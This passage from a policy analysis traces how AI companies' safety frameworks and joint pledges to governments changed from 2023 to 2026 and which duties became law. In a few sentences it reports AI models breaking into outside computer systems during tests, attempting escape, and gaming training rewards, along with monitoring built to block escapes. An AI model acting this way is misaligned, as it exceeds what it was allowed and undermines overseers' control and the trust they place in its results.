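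| Gene synthesis screening protocol (companies) | November 2009 | None identified | None | Still running; US funding rules issued in 2026 take over part of it | Epstein and colleagues; NTI |
| 14-day limit on embryo culture (scientific society) | 2006 | May 2021, when the society made it conditional | None | Still running in a weaker form; law in some countries | International Society for Stem Cell Research |
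| Restraint on heritable gene editing (scientists) | 2015 | November 2018, when one scientist broke it | None | Still running; a specific crime in China since 2021 | International summit statements |

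## AI company safety frameworks since 2023

Unlike the biologists' pauses, the AI companies' pledges to pause take effect only under certain conditions, and each company decides whether those conditions have been met. The pledges appear in the companies' safety frameworks, which are public policies on testing models for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have published one since.

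### Anthropic's if-then promises

Anthropic wrote its policy for harms that its models could not yet cause, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, so it made its promises conditional. If a model reached a certain capability level, the company would have to put matching safeguards in place or pause.

Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3, for more dangerous models, required better filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above, which would likely cost the most to implement, mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

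The first version of Anthropic's framework had a narrow exception. According to Williams and Freund, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and more capable AI would help to stop it.

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original policy |
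| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Loosened the testing rules, widened the exception and added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the research threshold in two and added one for helping states' weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security has to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and dropped the pause pledge |
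| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the research threshold and stated that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again and limited who sees unredacted risk reports |

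### Version 2 and the first real test

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had missed a few of its own requirements. It finished its latest round of tests three days late, and some of the tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The policy also required tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from the danger level, but in one area the company had not designed its tests to leave that margin.

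Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. But version 2.0 dealt with two of them by relaxing the rules. It extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six and made the sixfold margin a rough estimate. Anthropic argued that the short interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but the company was assessing its own compliance while rewriting the rules it had failed to meet.

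Version 2.0's wider exception to the pause pledge mattered more. Previously, another developer had to be on the brink of causing a catastrophe before Anthropic could use the exception. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could use it once another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. For its last 16 months, the pledge therefore depended partly on how Anthropic's competitors behaved.

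The policy's clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic could not determine from its tests whether its newest model would significantly help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, and it added the safeguards because of that uncertainty. It could instead have cited the uncertainty to argue that the model had not reached the threshold, so the decision is good evidence that the promise affected its behaviour.

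In the same month, however, version 2.2 narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone finding a way past the filters than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but it is harder for outsiders to give a company full credit for meeting a requirement that it narrowed in the month the requirement first applied.

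### What version 3 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 removed the sequence of future safety levels as well as the pause pledge. Anthropic also stopped promising to protect its model weights against theft by states. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt this level of security, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The April 2025 vote in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance similarly turned the banks' duties into recommendations.

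The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under version 2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

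Version 3.4 clarified that this threshold applies to the overall pace of progress. If AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep progress steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and acknowledges that it has been hard to define.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them whatever other companies do. It also kept an executive responsible for the policy and a confidential channel for staff to report violations. The main additions were a public list of safety goals, which the company says are not firm commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to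 justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic published its August 2026 report within the six-month limit. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company is therefore willing to publish some unwelcome conclusions. But it writes the reports itself, and it has to get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has passed the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

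The current policy has two firm promises to delay, and both apply only to models past the research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |

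Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Pausing would probably harm Anthropic most in that situation, which is the one the company says it is worried about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that its competitors had not made the same one. It argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. It also argued that no company could achieve some safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

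The old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The tests left the company plenty of room for judgement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

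These are real problems, but the competitive one already existed when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause is most valuable when competitors don't pause, because a company needs little persuading to stop when everyone else has. The company acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "has not yet arisen", and it dropped the pledge before ever having to pause under it.

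Some critics accused Anthropic of making the pledge sound more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that many people thought it was binding and that the company failed to correct them. Other critics say the original pledge was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Anthropic either broke a firm pledge or benefited for more than two years from a misunderstanding it could have cleared up.

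Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, still think Anthropic chose the best of three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which it believed would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. It chose the third option, which was to drop the pledge and explain why. Williams and Freund conclude that openness about limits is better than a promise the company would not keep.

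That conclusion depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If there was a reasonable chance it would have paused, the pledge was worth more than they allow. The pledge also influenced the company before any pause was due, since Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build its filters in time. Williams and Freund do acknowledge that releasing a model in breach of the pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report that admits to an unacceptable risk will not cause the same reaction.

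They also think Anthropic could have promised more without much expense, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. They argue that if competition is the real obstacle, the company should push harder for regulation that binds all AI companies.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. The first version graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing a model if its risk remained critical despite them.

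The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took effect in April and has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list because it did not think the risk fitted that definition of harm.

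OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as adding stronger requirements. But the revision also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in an area of risk if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

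These conditions are stricter than the ones in Anthropic's 2024 exception, and the duty to announce the change would make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly. The duty to stay more protective than the competitor is less reassuring. If the competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would satisfy it, so the constraint would have to come mostly from the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

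*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, found the second version better structured than the first but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI's executives can also reject the advice of the internal group that assesses models, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

OpenAI has nevertheless acted on its thresholds. In July 2025 it released an agent with the safeguards for High biological capability, though it had no definite proof that the agent had reached that level. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with the first model it treated as High in that area. As with Anthropic's ASL-3 decision, OpenAI applied the safeguards and went ahead with both releases, so neither case tested whether it would stop a release if the safeguards weren't ready.

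Companies also need staff to follow their safety frameworks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It set "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, along with earlier warning levels. If a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps such as more precise testing. This pledge was softer than Anthropic's because it allowed alternatives to pausing.

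In February 2025, Google DeepMind added that some safeguards would do little good unless other developers used them too. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on what others did. Anthropic took a very similar position a year later.

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, after promising at the Seoul summit to produce one. It said it would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing any critical-risk model it could not make safe. The limit on releases was especially important for Meta because it had released the weights of many of its models, and a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

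The companies borrowed good ideas from each other. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which dangers to track, and says two of its internal reports parallel ones Anthropic had introduced. But similar exceptions also appeared in quick succession. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind made some of its safeguards depend on what competitors do in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. Williams and Freund worried in 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises, but by then the largest developers had already been moving in that direction for more than a year.

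### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on competitors. Its reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost".

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about and chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall and a B- for its safety framework. OpenAI got a C+ for its framework, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

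In 2023 the institute organised an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most powerful training runs for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's campaign. The institute also chose the reviewers and keeps their individual grades confidential.

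Anyone can use the companies' own documents to check the finding that they have weakened or voided their pause pledges. It is clearly right about Anthropic, and Google DeepMind's 2025 change also fits. It is more debatable for OpenAI, whose framework still requires it to halt development at the Critical threshold, although the clause on competitors weakens its duty to apply safeguards. "Weakened or voided" is a broad category that covers both OpenAI's conditional exception and Anthropic's removal of its pledge.

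The reviewers gave companies little credit for new statements about slowing or pausing development. Anthropic and OpenAI had each recently endorsed having the option to do so, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But these proposals would take effect only if leading companies in several countries all stopped under terms that outsiders could verify, and no company offered to stop first.

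### The pauses of summer 2026

Weeks after the Index appeared, two of the four companies did pause some of their training. In July, several OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra.

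On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models the company meant to release. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause the same day. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at that point and restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the company's first Critical model and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

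OpenAI had promised to halt development at this threshold until it had specified suitable safeguards, so the episode was the closest test yet of a pause pledge. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of that being monitored. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model.

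OpenAI appears to have kept the promise only in part, with a real but short delay. By its own account, the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach, so the threshold may not have caused it. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls after those two weeks. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work. It released Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient.

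Anthropic also paused some training six months after it dropped its pledge. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by other organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

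Anthropic had also slowed down earlier in the year, before the six-week delay it announced in November. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also kept its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking abilities, and announced in May that it would widely release models of similar ability once it had stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

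Anthropic has therefore held back more visibly since dropping the pledge than it did while the pledge was in force. One explanation is that its models have become more dangerous, so it has had more reason to hold back. These decisions weaken the argument that the company would slow down only if a formal promise forced it to. However, when pauses are voluntary, outsiders can't know when the next one will come or how long it will last. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler welcomed both companies' pauses as a first step but called for slowdowns that are "predictable" and "verifiable" across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions".

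### Weapons and military use

Two older promises each ruled out a whole kind of customer or product. In June 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, after thousands of employees had protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. It said it would continue other work with armed forces, such as cybersecurity and training.

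Google removed these promises from its AI principles in February 2025, after six years and eight months. It promised human oversight and respect for international law instead. Two senior executives justified the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. No law replaced the ban, so it counts as abandoned.

OpenAI's usage policies once prohibited using its models for "weapons development" and for "military and warfare". In January 2024 the company removed the phrase "military and warfare" but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said the change would allow national security work such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. The change attracted attention only after journalists at The Intercept noticed the new wording. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence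 company Anduril on stopping hostile drones.

The Future of Life Institute found the same shift across the industry between 2024 and 2026, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved from banning military uses to seeking defence partnerships. Some kept narrower limits. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Index's reviewers still criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", but giving up the contract is one of the few cases in which an AI company has kept to a limit at an obvious and immediate cost.

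### How the promises are coded

The table treats each framework as one commitment, so the loss of Anthropic's pause pledge counts as a weakening. The date each framework weakened depends on whether an exception for competitors' behaviour counts as a material weakening. If it does, Google DeepMind's framework weakened after about 9 months, Anthropic's after 13 and OpenAI's after 16.

| Commitment | Start | First material weakening | End | Outcome | Source |
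|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | February 2026, when it dropped its pause pledge (October 2024 if a wider exception counts) | None | Still running | Anthropic; Williams and Freund |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | None clearly identified (April 2025 if a new exception counts) | None | Still running | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | February 2025, when some safeguards came to depend on competitors | None | Still running | Google DeepMind |
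| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | By June 2026, according to the AI Safety Index | None | Still running | Meta; Future of Life Institute |
| Google's weapons pledge | June 2018 | None identified before its end | February 2025 | Abandoned | Google |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | By 2023 | None identified before its end | January 2024 | Abandoned; a narrower ban on weapons remained | OpenAI's usage policies |

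## AI companies' joint pledges and the move into law

AI companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks whenever they like, but the leading developers have also made joint pledges to governments, in July 2023, May 2024 and September 2026. No government can penalise a company for breaking any of these pledges, although California and the European Union have since turned parts of the first two into law.

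| Pledge | Signatories | Main duties | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models for dangers, protect their weights, report publicly on what they can do | None | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul), May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, set limits on risk, stop if safeguards can't keep a model within them | February 2025, for the framework | None |
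| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 | Set up internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | None | None |

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

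The companies made eight promises. They would red-team their models, which means having insiders and outsiders attack them to find dangerous weaknesses, and would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to help users identify AI-generated images and audio, publicly report their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

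The wording gave companies a lot of discretion. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 had promised very little. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text didn't explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could arguably find a serious problem, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test.

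The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

### How much of the pledge outsiders could verify

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight promises, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence, and leaks and news reports did not count.

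The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better. The six highest scorers had all signed in the first round, and each got at least 60 percent, so the other ten averaged at most about 47 percent.

The gap may have causes other than early signing. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the first group had 17. The top six are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and they include the developers of the most capable models, so they had more to test and write about.

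Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. With three indicators and 16 companies, that is about 8 of 48 possible points. Five companies earned all of those points, and the other 11 earned none.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so a company with a zero may still have kept it. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe how it catches disloyal staff. Some signatories also develop few models, so they had few weights to protect. The low score for security is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than a low score for public reporting would be.

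The scores can also be too generous. They rely on companies' descriptions of themselves, and the search went back to the start of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it was doing before it signed. The 53 percent is best understood as the share of the pledge that an outsider could confirm from company documents, which is still a poor result for a promise meant to earn public trust.

### The Seoul commitments

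Companies from Asia, Europe and the Middle East joined the American developers in the second pledge, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories included Samsung, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

This pledge was more demanding. Each company promised to publish a framework setting thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text the British government published.

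The Seoul text made no exception for what competitors were doing, so the exceptions that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI later wrote into their own frameworks are hard to reconcile with it. The companies could reply that the pledge let them choose their own thresholds, and therefore change them. That is probably true, but it makes the promise to stop much weaker.

The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver published theirs well in advance. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 published theirs around the time of the summit, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Cohere also published one that February. At least ten of the original 16 companies roughly met the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that did not.

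Even that count is a little generous, because it includes xAI, whose document was a draft that applied only to future models. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months but took about six.

Nobody had the job of responding when a company failed to keep its pledge. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available weeks before it published details of the safety testing. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no government took the matter further.

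### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The third pledge, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed a summer in which AI companies' models repeatedly broke into outside computer systems. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed it with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is about a page long and describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. Second, a separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor checks it too. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes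 the problems.

The outside audit is the most useful part, since neither earlier pledge required one. But the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, and the company chooses those controls. Certification under the chemical industry's Responsible Care has the same limitation. The four layers also don't include publishing the auditor's findings.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no enforcement mechanism was announced, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both described the agreement as a start, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished.

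Companies were still adding pledges in December. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that signed ten principles drawn up after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Which duties are now law

Three laws now cover some of what the companies had promised.

| Law | In effect | What the largest developers must do | Maximum penalty |
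|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

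SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, legally required the companies it covers to do what was central to the Seoul pledge, which was to publish a safety framework. Its full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must also report on each new model when they release it and give state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not retaliate against staff who warn of serious dangers.

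The fines are small for companies of this size. The law's full duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. As a share of revenue, the EU's maximum is at least 15 times as high.

The EU's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

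### Publishing a framework and keeping it strong

A law that makes a company follow its own framework doesn't stop the company from weakening it. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for ignoring its framework, but it can lawfully replace a strict framework with a lax one. After any material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it. The company had already published a separate framework for complying with the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Companies can therefore keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. This is sensible legal caution, but it may leave the promises people care about most unenforceable.

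Legislators in both states had tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the original RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

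Europe has gone furthest in regulating what a framework contains. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code must define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are at acceptable levels. They must also protect the model against theft by outsiders and insiders. The companies still propose the levels, but the Commission can challenge an inadequate assessment and restrict a model's access to the European market. It has had those powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how strictly it will use them.

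### Congress and the state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general safety law for advanced AI and no law overriding the states' rules. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House (2026) proposed a national framework in March, and in July the FTC sought comments on a statement saying that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's. Neither the framework nor the FTC statement is a statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information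 Center, a campaign group, argues that the president and the FTC have no power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

But states can weaken their own laws even when no one overrides them. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version based mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Butler's group said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

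The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced on 23 July. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was among the original cosponsors. The bill would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and duties would depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The introduced bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

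Those areas are the core of the California and New York laws, so the exact wording matters. In November Trahan proposed that the federal law override only weaker state rules. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under Trahan's approach. If states could not demand more than the federal rule, New York would lose that deadline, and people there would have less protection than before.

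The Senate is no closer to agreement. On the day the companies signed the Joint Commitment, Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, blocked it, saying it gave the board too much power and that any federal standard also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz was working on a different bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

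*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. That improves the prospects for a federal law that leaves stronger state rules in place, but Trump opposes new AI safety legislation and could veto such a law.

### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Wildeford argues that voluntary practices help prepare for legislation. Nobody knows in advance which safety rules will work, and a bad rule can be hard to remove. If companies try a practice first, legislators can see whether it is workable before they require it. Safety practices that American airlines adopted through their trade associations later became a basis for federal rules. A common practice can also gain legal force without a new statute, because courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent.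 Some Canadian chemical companies hesitated to sign the first Responsible Care statement for that reason.

SB 53 fits this argument well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California's legislators voted in 2025, so the companies could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. The EU's code builds on the same kind of framework.

But a pledge can also make a law look unnecessary. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the White House commitments would help bring about regulation or block it. The 2026 agreement gave some support to the worry that pledges block regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' statement of principles but declined to commit to any legislation, and Trump told reporters that the companies could be trusted to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people". Senator Brian Schatz doubted that companies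 preparing for some of the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their value.

There is little sign that the pledge stopped a law that would otherwise have passed. Trump already opposed AI safety legislation, Congress was already deadlocked, and Cruz's stated objections to Warner's bill had nothing to do with the pledge. People can also support the pledge whether or not they want a law. Some signatories want legislation. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act two weeks before it signed the pledge, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The Cato Institute generally favours light regulation, and its article *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation.

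The more serious problem may be a lack of time. Wildeford, who broadly favours voluntary commitments, points out that aviation had decades to turn its practices into rules, and that safety law often follows a disaster. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. If an AI accident could be far larger, it would be unwise to wait for one to find out which promises are too weak.

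The American experience so far supports a modest version of the first argument. Voluntary frameworks helped produce state laws within about two years, but those laws mostly require what the largest companies were already doing and leave out the promise to stop.

### A standards body, and the antitrust problem

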